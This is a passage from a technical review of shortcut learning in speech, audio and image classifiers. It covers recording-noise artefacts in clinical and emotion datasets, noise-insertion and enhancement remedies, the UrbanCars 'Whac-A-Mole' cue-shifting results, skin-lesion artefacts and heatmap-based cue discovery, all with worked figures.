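| Large-v3 retrained with the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The last model also invented words for only 2.4% of the room-noise clips. Adding the phrases made it more likely to invent words for other noise than its counterpart trained without them, but this pair was an exception. Zolkepli trained 33 such pairs with different settings, and adding the phrases reduced invented words in 31 of them and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32.

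The experiment does not show that the phrases themselves mattered. Leaving them out raised the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 47% to 77%, so any extra speech might have helped. A third training set with the same amount of ordinary speech in place of the phrases would settle this.

### Classifiers that work without the speech

Shortcuts are better documented in speech classification, where a model assigns a whole recording to one of a few classes. For example, if patients and healthy volunteers record in different rooms, a model can learn to predict the diagnosis from the sound of the room.

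Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, examined two collections that researchers use to detect dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system. The average SNR in UA-Speech was 3.7 dB for healthy speakers and −7.6 dB for speakers with dysarthria. In TORGO, the averages were 2.1 and −4.0 dB. The researchers cut each recording into parts with and without speech, then trained separate classifiers on each. The table shows how many speakers four of the classifiers identified correctly:

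| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed sound features | 81.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional network | 95.2% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| Auto-encoder | 98.8% | 100.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, not retrained | 54.8% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

Schu and colleagues suggest that pretraining the wav2vec 2.0 network on a large amount of speech made its features less sensitive to noise, but the features also carried little information about dysarthria. The other three classifiers did better on both collections when their input contained no speech.

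Alzheimer's research has the same problem. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* (2024) studied ADReSSo, a set of recordings in which people describe a picture. Classifiers given only the non-speech parts reached an average AUC of 0.66, and they reached 0.75 on a smaller Spanish set.

File formats may explain part of this. In ADReSSo, 16 of the 77 healthy speakers had files with a constant bit rate, while every patient's file had a variable one. A classifier that recognised those 16 and guessed on everyone else would have an AUC of about 0.60, so bit rate alone probably can't explain the 0.66. In the Spanish set, 16 of the 21 patients but 2 of the 18 healthy speakers had recordings with a low sampling rate. Converting every file to that rate did not remove the problem.

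Room acoustics may also matter. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a measure of reverberation differed between patients and healthy speakers in ADReSSo's training recordings, but not significantly in its test recordings. Background noise levels did not differ significantly in either set.

Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026) turned the non-speech test into public software in *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*. The program trains a classifier on only the non-speech parts of recordings, and better-than-chance results suggest that recording conditions predict the class. Speech missed by the voice detector could also produce such results, but in the Spanish dataset, hand-marked and automatic boundaries gave similar scores.

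A result at chance does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts. The 2024 Alzheimer's study points out that differences in recording conditions may be more noticeable while someone is speaking. Reverberation is a likely example, since it occurs only when there is sound for the room to reflect.

### Cleaning the recordings

Noise reduction, the obvious form of removal, did not reliably help in the Alzheimer's study. On ADReSSo, it even raised the AUC of wav2vec features on the non-speech parts. On the Spanish recordings, it did not solve the problem alone, but equalising the loudness first brought the scores closer to chance. The noise-reduction network could not remove reverberation.

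Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested noise reduction on five more collections. These are the F1 scores of classifiers using wav2vec features:

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Non-speech parts | Non-speech parts after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
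| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Noise reduction clearly weakened the cue in TORGO and UCLASS but left it usable. With another set of features, noise reduction raised the non-speech score for MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87.

Some of these scores are weak evidence in either direction. Each test set contained about 20% of the speakers, or three people for TORGO and seven or eight for MDVR-KCL. The F1 score used here weights each class by its size, and 209 of the 275 participants in DAIC-WOZ were not depressed. A classifier that never diagnosed depression would therefore score about 0.66, which makes the 0.74 on silence less alarming than it looks.

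Jouaiti and Ma equalised the overall volume of the TORGO recordings because loudness was the most influential feature in one classifier. This did not help, as the score on the non-speech parts stayed high, at 0.92.

### Giving each group the other group's noise

In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (2024), Amiri and Kodrasi proposed adding noise instead of removing it. Their method adds noise from a patient's recording to a healthy speaker's, and vice versa, so that both recordings contain both noises.

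The volume has to match too, or a classifier could still use the difference. Let a and b be the two recordings, with speech powers P_a and P_b. Before adding b's noise to a, the program multiplies it by

Γ = √(P_a / P_b)

Suppose a's speech has a power of 4 and its noise a power of 0.4, while b's speech has a power of 1 and its noise a power of 0.1. Both recordings have an SNR of 10 dB. The factor for adding b's noise to a is √(4/1) = 2. Doubling the noise's amplitude quadruples its power from 0.1 to 0.4, so it is as loud relative to a's speech as it was relative to b's. The factor for adding a's noise to b is 1/2, which reduces the noise's power from 0.4 to 0.1. Each recording then contains both noises, each at an SNR of 10 dB.

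In practice, nobody has the noise as a separate recording, so the program finds the parts without speech, joins them together and repeats them until they are long enough. It then subtracts the power of this noise from the power of the whole recording to estimate the power of the speech. This assumes the noise is fairly steady, which Amiri and Kodrasi consider reasonable in a clinic.

They tested the method on clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy speakers, adding a different noise to each group, such as a kitchen for one and a living room for the other. The table gives accuracy for noise at 20 dB, averaged over three pairs of noises:

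| Training | Convolutional network, noisy test | Convolutional network, clean test | wav2vec 2.0, noisy test | wav2vec 2.0, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 54.1% | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| Other group's noise, known exactly | 70.5% | 68.3% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| Other group's noise, estimated | 76.3% | 67.4% | 86.3% | 77.3% |

With standard training, the convolutional network was nearly perfect when the noise indicated the correct answer and barely better than guessing when it did not. Adding the exact noise almost closed this gap. Adding estimated noise left a larger gap but gave almost the same accuracy on clean speech.

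The method was less useful for faint noise. At 40 dB, where speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, the standard convolutional network scored 84.8% on noisy speech and 77.2% on clean speech. Adding estimated noise closed the gap but lowered the score on clean speech to 69.7%.

### Four emotions with four noises

Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, extended the method to more than two classes and compared it directly with removing noise. They used 5,531 clean recordings, each labelled angry, happy, sad or neutral, from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. They added a different background noise to the recordings for each emotion: a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria.

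A small classifier predicted the emotion from wav2vec features. The researchers trained it on four of the five recording sessions and tested it on the fifth, so no test speaker appeared in training. They report accuracy averaged over the emotions, where guessing would give 25%. Training and testing on clean speech gave 59.3%, an estimate of the accuracy possible from speech alone.

With four classes, each recording can receive noise from three others. The most thorough version adds all of them:

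ŷ_a = s_a + n_a + Σ_{b≠a} Γ_{b→a} n̂_b

Here s_a and n_a are the speech and noise in the original recording, n̂_b is the exact or estimated noise from a recording of emotion b, and Γ_{b→a} is the same scaling factor as before. Every training example then contains all four noises.

The researchers also tried two lighter versions. One adds noise from a single randomly chosen emotion, with a new choice in every epoch. The other pairs recordings within each batch of training examples and swaps their noises, as in the two-class method. This table gives accuracy on speech with its original noise and on clean speech:

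| Training | Noisy test, 20 dB | Clean test, 20 dB | Noisy test, 10 dB | Clean test, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.5% | 44.2% | 94.4% | 28.2% |
| All other noises, known | 53.3% | 52.3% | 44.7% | 45.8% |
| All other noises, estimated | 48.0% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| One random noise, known | 74.3% | 47.9% | 86.8% | 37.1% |
| One random noise, estimated | 71.8% | 48.1% | 89.2% | 28.0% |
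| Paired recordings, known noise | 75.3% | 46.9% | 86.6% | 36.4% |
| Paired recordings, estimated noise | 73.2% | 49.1% | 88.8% | 28.3% |

At 10 dB, the standard classifier had learned the noises. It scored 94.4% with them and 28.2% without them. Adding all the other known noises brought the two scores within about a point of each other.

Clean accuracy was still 13.5 points below the 59.3% from clean training. One drawback is that the noises add up. Four noises, each at an SNR of 10 dB, have four times the power of one, which lowers the overall SNR to about 4 dB, and more classes would lower it further.

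### Why one random noise was not enough

Amiri and colleagues explain that the inserted noise changes in every epoch, while a recording's original noise stays the same. The classifier can therefore learn to ignore the inserted noise and keep using the original noise.

Counting the possible combinations suggests a further reason. Suppose the four emotions are equally common, and an angry recording with kitchen noise receives park noise, which belongs to happy recordings. A happy recording with added kitchen noise contains the same two noises. A classifier that recognises them can rule out the other two emotions and be right half the time without using the speech. When the test recording contains only its original kitchen noise, no second noise suggests an emotion other than anger. With two classes, one inserted noise is enough to stop the classifier from telling them apart by noise, because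 both groups then contain both noises.

The lighter versions still improved accuracy on clean speech in several cases. At 20 dB with estimated noise, pairing gave 49.1%, slightly more than the 47.8% from adding all the noises, so a developer who expected only clean speech would have little reason to add them all. Adding all the noises had a much clearer advantage at 10 dB, with 37.9% against about 28%.

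### Why speech enhancement failed

For removal, the researchers used two *speech enhancement* networks, which take a noisy recording and estimate the clean speech. One predicts the clean spectrogram directly, and the other is a generative model. They enhanced the training recordings and trained the emotion classifier on the result. These are the scores for noise at 10 dB:

| Test speech | Trained on output of the direct network | Trained on output of the generative network |
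|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 52.7% | 31.9% |
| Clean | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Enhanced by the direct network | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Enhanced by the generative network | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The score of 85.4% is well above the 59.3% that the same type of classifier reached on clean speech, so the additional accuracy can hardly come from the emotion in the voice. Enhancement must have left some of the noise or introduced distortions that depended on it. Because each emotion had its own noise, the classifier could use these traces to tell the emotions apart. Inpainting could leave similar traces in images of skin.

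The scores also stayed above 59.3% when one network enhanced the training speech and the other enhanced the test speech, so both networks leave at least some of the same traces.

The low scores on clean speech are harder to interpret because the researchers tested it without enhancement, whereas a developer who enhanced the training data would normally enhance new recordings too. Some errors may reflect the difference between enhanced and ordinary recordings rather than reliance on the traces. Running the clean test set through the same enhancement networks would have separated these two explanations.

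### The cost of estimating the noise

The best insertion results require the exact noise, which the researchers had only because they added it themselves. With estimated noise at 10 dB, adding all the other noises left a gap of 12 points between noisy and clean speech, compared with 66 for standard training. At 20 dB there was almost no gap, but accuracy on clean speech fell from 52.3% to 47.8%.

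In the earlier Parkinson's study, Amiri and Kodrasi found that their estimates of speech power were accurate, so they attributed the remaining gap to the imitation noise. Short pieces of background noise joined end to end do not sound quite like continuous noise. Each class therefore has its own noise in natural form and the others' in artificial form, and a classifier may learn to tell the two apart. Frames pasted onto skin images could fail in the same way. Meetings and cafeterias may be especially difficult, because a voice detector can mistake background conversation for the speaker.

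The synthetic design has other limits. Each emotion always had the same type of noise, whereas real correlations usually have exceptions. The researchers added noise on top of the speech, but microphones, rooms and file compression change the speech itself, and adding background noise cannot balance those changes. The researchers also never tested an emotion with another emotion's noise. This counterfactual insertion test would expose a remaining shortcut more directly than testing on clean speech does.

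### Random noise in real collections

In *SEAM*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) provide a test with natural correlations. They trained a classifier to distinguish scripted from spontaneous speech in job interviews. Their scripted examples came from audiobooks and spoken Wikipedia articles, and their spontaneous ones from podcasts and a general speech collection. A model trained on this data could easily learn to treat clean audio as a sign of scripted speech.

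To prevent this, the researchers collected about 14 hours of room noise, breathing and microphone sounds. During training, the program added a random clip to part of each example. They tested the classifier on held-out recordings from the same collections and on 720 interview clips, which included clean and less clean recordings of both kinds of speech:

| Training | AUC, same collections | AUC, interviews |
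|---|---|---|
| With inserted noise | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| With SpecAugment | 0.941 | 0.820 |
| Without inserted noise | 0.949 | 0.752 |

Inserting noise made the classifier score slightly worse on familiar collections and much better on interviews. SpecAugment, apparently used in place of the noise, gave about half the benefit. The researchers had already equalised loudness and filtered out very low frequencies in every case, so this milder form of removal had not been enough.

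Random noise probably worked here because the misleading cue was the general cleanliness of scripted speech, which almost any added noise weakens. In the emotion study, by contrast, each class had a distinctive noise that stayed in the recording. The comparison comes from short training runs, but a 15-point difference on unedited interviews is strong evidence for inserting noise.

### Other sounds as shortcuts

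*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) extends the tests beyond speech by mixing sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds. The benchmark kept 16,378 mixtures after people had checked them. Classifiers had to learn a new sound from one or five examples. Many methods did well when the test sounds had the same backgrounds as the examples, but lost much of their accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Large pretrained audio models had the same weakness despite their broad pretraining.

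Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, used pairs of sounds that occur together in AudioSet. They trained one classifier on clips where the target sound came with a second sound, and another on clips without it. *Recall* here averages the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier identified correctly:

| Target and second sound | Trained with both, tested with both | Trained with both, tested without the second | Trained and tested without the second |
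|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.899 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.762 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.856 |

The first four classifiers had learned a shortcut, but the one for dogs and clocks had not. Choosing clips without the second sound avoided most of the loss for liquids. But at least one classifier trained this way, the one for applause, did worse when the second sound was present. Its score fell from 0.899 to 0.801 when there was laughter.

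To find such shortcuts automatically, Bolaños and colleagues hid short stretches of each clip to see which ones affected the prediction. Audio-language models described the important stretches, and a language model picked out recurring descriptions. The program correctly named laughter, male speech and speaking as cues, but described wind only as "continuous sound". The earlier *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) used the same kind of search to locate coughs that researchers had added to emotional speech, with an average AUC of 0.92. A steady hum would be harder to find this way because it is present in every stretch of the recording.

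## Does suppressing one cue shift the model to another?

Most photographs and recordings contain several misleading cues. Developers who suppress these cues one at a time expect the model to rely more on the object's genuine features, but critics expect it to rely more on the misleading cues that remain.

### A linear model with too few examples

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied a very simple model where this can happen. The correct answer y is an exact weighted sum of the genuine features z, and each spurious feature s is another weighted sum of the same features. A spurious feature therefore adds no information, and deleting it leaves the genuine features intact. The difficulty arises because the model is *overparameterised*, meaning it has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights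 fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

One of their examples has two spurious features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃,  s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂,  s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃

The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and y is 2. Three inputs (z₁, s₁ and s₂) equal 1, so their weights must add up to 2. The smallest weights that do this are 2/3 each. If the developer deletes s₂, two inputs remain and each gets a weight of 1, so the weight on s₁ rises from 2/3 to 1 even though s₁ itself hasn't changed.

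The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃, but using s₁ gives z₂ a hidden weight of −3 times the weight on s₁. This is −2 with both spurious features and −3 after the deletion, while the true weight is 2. The table shows the error on two test examples, for which the correct answer is 4:

| Spurious features used | Weight on s₁ | Error on (1, 1, 0) | Error on (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
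| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| s₁ only | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | none | 2 | 2 |

Deleting s₂ helps on the example where s₂ was misleading and hurts on the other. It will affect groups of people or images that differ in these features just as unequally.

Deleting every spurious feature works here, but in other cases it can raise the error. If the only spurious feature were s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the model would give it a weight of 1, and z₂ would happen to get the right hidden weight. Deleting s would then worsen predictions for examples that vary in z₂ and improve them for examples that vary in z₃.

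Balancing the dataset doesn't determine whether deleting a spurious feature raises or lowers the error. Suppose that the label is y = z₁ + z₃, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄, and the training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both examples have s = 1, but y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so s gives no information about y in training. The model still gives s a weight of 1/3. Deleting s lowers the total squared error from 1.89 to 1 on the test examples (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), but raises it from 0.44 to 1 on (0, 0, 1, −2) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both test sets have the same values of s and y as the training set. Khani and Liang proved that deleting the spurious feature can have either effect for nearly any values of that feature and the label, including balanced ones, when there are at least four genuine features and fewer examples than features.

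All of this depends on a shortage of data. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between networks with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

### What deleting a cue did to each group

Khani and Liang also trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. An extra yes-or-no input stated whether the person was wearing earrings. They then trained networks without that input, though any earrings were still visible in the photographs:

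| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick, no earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall performance fell by one percentage point, much less than the worst F1 losses from inserting frames and rulers into skin images. But this overall figure includes a gain of 26 points for the smallest group and a loss of 11 for people who wore both.

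Unlabelled data can recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers had the original network label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without the earrings input on both these labels and the real ones. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy and could not be misled by the earrings input.

They also tested whether deleting one cue increased reliance on another. Networks with inputs for both hair colour and earrings lost 15.4 points when the earrings input took its most harmful value for each photograph. Networks without the hair-colour input lost 16.8 points. The shift was in the predicted direction but small.

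### Cars with two misleading cues

The best-known evidence for a large shift comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images, and both are misleading in only 0.25%.

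Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below this level when one or both cues were misleading. A plus sign means accuracy rose.

| Training | Accuracy, training mix | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
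| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| EIIL, after one epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, after two epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Dropping images to balance one cue solved the problem for that cue but more than tripled the loss from the other. Balancing the backgrounds also roughly halved the loss when both cues were misleading, so it did more than shift errors from one cue to the other.

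EIIL infers labels for the cues from the mistakes of a briefly trained network, and the result depends on when that training stops. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. EIIL therefore corrected mainly for the background with the one-epoch network and for the object with the two-epoch network, and each time it increased the final model's reliance on the other cue.

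Li and colleagues proposed the Last Layer Ensemble to handle both cues. It trains a separate final layer for each type of augmentation, such as swapping backgrounds or objects, and another layer that estimates which kind of change a new image shows. The network combines the final layers' outputs according to that estimate. The method doesn't require labels for the cues in each image, but someone has to identify the cues and supply a way to vary them.

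### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in a natural dataset, ImageNet. Many of its photographs of cartons carry the Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues had found. When Li's team laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the networks they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

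They then retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at other cues. Before retraining, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After retraining on images in random painting styles, or with swapped backgrounds, the gain was 36 points, which they counted as greater reliance on the watermark.

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference of six points amounts to three photographs. Across all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points without either augmentation, 25.9 after the style augmentation and 25.0 after the background augmentation. These differences are too small to show that either augmentation strengthened the watermark shortcut.

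Pretraining produced a clearer trade-off. A Vision Transformer trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of objects, compared with 50.4 for a network trained only on ImageNet. But it lost 10.4 points when backgrounds were changed, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet network.

### Lost support or greater reliance

A larger loss from the second cue doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it more. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this with a model in which the object and the cues each provide independent evidence. The odds that the model assigns to the correct answer are

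odds = (odds from the object × odds from cues that agree) / odds from cues that disagree

and the prediction is correct if the result is above 1.

Suppose the object's appearance indicates the right label 90% of the time (odds of 9), the background 95% (19) and a watermark 80% (4). For an image with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the odds of the right label are 9 × 4 / 19 = 1.9, so the model labels it correctly. If the developer randomises the watermark in training, the model ignores it, and the odds fall to 9 / 19 = 0.47. The model now gets this image wrong, although it gives the background the same weight as before, because the watermark no longer offsets part of the background's influence.

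When both cues are misleading, randomising the watermark raises the odds of the correct answer from 0.12 to 0.47, so the model still favours the wrong answer, but less strongly. Randomising both cues raises the odds to 9. Alavi proved that in this model, treating more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in other groups.

The prediction held in photographs of birds with a misleading background and a faint watermark, except that here the watermark agreed with the label in 90% of training images:

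| Cues randomised in training | Accuracy, only background misleading | Accuracy, only watermark misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

Treating one cue lowered accuracy by about four to six points where only the other was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 27 points. This drop can be much larger when many cues remain. In a set of cat and dog pictures with eight artificial cues, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only untreated cues were misleading.

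Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated some of the earlier tests. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a briefly trained network gets wrong, reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds from 8.3 points to 1.2. The loss from misleading objects grew from 10.1 points to 16.4, repeating the Whac-A-Mole pattern. But this network relied on the object less by the counterfactual test, since swapping the object changed 13.7% of its predictions, compared with 18.0% after ordinary training. Lost support therefore explains the larger loss from misleading objects better than a shift in reliance does.

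A real shift is still possible. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) infer that removing a weak cue could leave a model more dependent on a strong one. They trained networks on photographs with informative backgrounds, watermarks or both, then tested them on images where these cues were random. The network trained with backgrounds did worst, the one trained with watermarks did best, and those trained with both were in between. This suggests that the watermark had weakened the reliance on backgrounds, much as two spurious features share the weight in Khani and Liang's example.

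The remaining cue can be the absence of the artefact the developer treated. When some skin images contain coloured patches, a network can learn both that a patch means "benign" and that no patch means "malignant". *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that penalising both rules during training gave the highest average accuracy on images without the bias, equal to that of a network trained on unbiased data.

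### Skin lesions from other sources

If a model stops using known artefacts and relies on the lesion instead, it should do better on photographs from any clinic. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* tested this on ISIC 2019 with the seven types of artefact from the 2020 study by Bissoto and colleagues. The researchers sorted the training images into over 90 groups by diagnosis and exact combination of artefacts, then trained a network with group distributionally robust optimisation. At test time, they also replaced everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture.

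They adapted that study's trap sets, in which the correlations reverse in testing, to make the strength of the bias adjustable. On the most biased version, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.58. Training by groups raised it to 0.68, and adding the noise at test time raised it to 0.74. An ordinary network tested on the noise-filled images also scored above 0.72, so the network had learned useful features of the lesion but had not used them while the artefacts were visible. On the least biased version, training by groups did worse than ordinary training, as expected when the artefacts still help.

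The results on four outside test sets were much less consistent. Training by groups helped on PH2, and on the ordinary photographs in Derm7pt when the training data were strongly biased. It did not help on Derm7pt's dermoscopic images. The full method, with noise at test time, had a consistent advantage only on PAD-UFES-20.

PH2 contains dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 contains ink, both similar to those in the training set, while Derm7pt has a different style of ruler and few dark corners. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to ignore the artefacts it was trained to ignore, rather than to rely on medically meaningful features in general. They also suspect that the original networks were using other background cues, which the noise removed. They did not measure reliance on any such cue before and after the treatment, so the results show that the benefit did not transfer, but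 not that the network had shifted to another cue.

Most studies would miss this kind of shift. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation checks only whether a model avoids shortcuts the researchers already know about.

### The cost of treating several cues together

Those who favour treating known artefacts can argue that developers should treat them all at once, and on UrbanCars this largely works. Li and colleagues tried four methods that used labels for both cues. None increased the loss from either cue, but accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%, depending on the method.

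The lowest score came from dropping images until all eight combinations of car, background and object were equally common. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images for each type of car, and both cues are misleading in about ten of each 4,000. Equalising the groups therefore leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images, while balancing the background alone leaves about 800. With a third cue of the same strength, the rarest combination would appear in half an image per type of car on average, so the training set would often have no images of it and the groups could not be equalised.

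Editing the images avoids this shortage by creating the missing combinations. When Alavi randomly swapped both backgrounds and objects, accuracy on the training mix fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1%. The Last Layer Ensemble, which also uses edited images, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the earlier study. Treating two known cues together therefore need not lower accuracy much.

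Those swaps were exact because the researchers had assembled the pictures from separate layers. When a generative model made the edits, Alavi's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0%. On datasets where the true background was known, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

Edits that damage the object are worse than edits that do nothing. In some of the edited bird photographs, Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the original label. When only the background was randomised, making this error in 5% of the edited images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both cues were randomised, an error rate of 10% reduced it only from 98.2% to 85.9%. Randomising both cues therefore made training more tolerant of bad edits.

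Labelling also takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues' group-based methods needed background and object labels for every image, in addition to the type of car. Seven artefacts and two diagnoses make 256 possible combinations, and to label a collection as large as ISIC 2019, the skin-lesion researchers had to train a classifier for each artefact on a smaller annotated set. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require researchers to specify which cues images share or how many cues there are. In a pretrained network's representation of UrbanCars, two images of different types of car are rarely very similar unless they share a background or object. The method finds these similar pairs and learns to separate them.

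Accuracy can also fall because the object is hard to recognise. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures with four artificial cues, ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on familiar data, but a model could reach only about 73% from the animals alone. The value of the extra 26 points depends on whether the cues will still be present when the model is used.

Suppressing a cue may bring little benefit when its correlation with the label is weaker. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that separate misleading features from useful ones inside the network. On handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial improvement until the cue and the label went together in more than 85% of cases. At 95%, most raised the AUC by about 5 to 10 points on a test set with the correlation reversed. Results on chest X-rays varied more.

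## How much must be known about a cue in advance?

Nobody can erase or paste an artefact without having noticed it, and noticing it is not always enough. To balance a dataset by dropping images, someone also has to record whether the artefact appears in each one. The main remedies have these requirements:

| Remedy | Name of the cue | Mask or template | Cue label for each example | Generative model |
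|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by inpainting | Yes | A mask for every affected image | No | For large holes |
| Cropping or background swapping | No | Outline of the object | No | Optional |
| Random insertion | Yes | A few templates | No | Only if the cue must fit its surroundings |
| Insertion only where the cue is missing | Yes | A few templates | Yes | Only if the cue must fit its surroundings |
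| Balancing by dropping or reweighting | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Broad augmentation | No, only properties that should not matter | No | No | Optional |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Yes | No | For a small balanced set | No |
| Class Artifact Compensation inside the network | Yes | No | For a sample | No |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | No | No | No, but a verdict on every edited image | Yes |

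Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the final layer of a trained network, using a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common.

Among the targeted remedies, random insertion requires the least information, because it adds artefacts without using the diagnosis or checking for artefacts already in the picture. Inpainting needs no separate labels, but drawing a mask for every affected image is more work than labelling it.

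### Looking through the examples

The simplest way to find a cue is to look through the data, though Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues also recommend reading earlier studies and asking experts in the field. The class ratio then shows whether a suspected artefact is more common in one class.

Annotating images for artefacts takes skilled labour. For Mikołajczyk and colleagues' study of generated skin images, a professional with over four years' experience of the ISIC archive and its biases annotated 6,000 real and synthetic pictures. Once a cue has been identified, software can sometimes do the labelling. The glasses in the face dataset were easy enough to recognise that a trained detector labelled all 58,658 pictures.

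Inspection can miss rare artefacts. If one image in 1,000 has a printed date, there is a 14% chance that a random sample of 2,000 contains none, and two or three examples would be too few to reliably estimate how the dates are split between classes. People also overlook artefacts that are common and clearly visible. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, had a source tag in the corner, and researchers used the collection for years without noticing.

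Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that an older type of image classifier recognised horses mainly by a tag in the photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network adapted to the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead, so inspecting the data alone could not have shown which model relied on the tag.

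### Sorting heatmaps by what the model used

Researchers can instead search the model's behaviour for cues. A heatmap shows which pixels influenced one prediction, but nobody can study thousands of heatmaps carefully. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts them into groups:

1. Make a heatmap for every image. The usual method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the network's output score backwards through the layers, dividing it according to how much each neuron contributed. If two neurons supplied three-quarters and one-quarter of a score of 10, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The scores of all the pixels add up to the original output.
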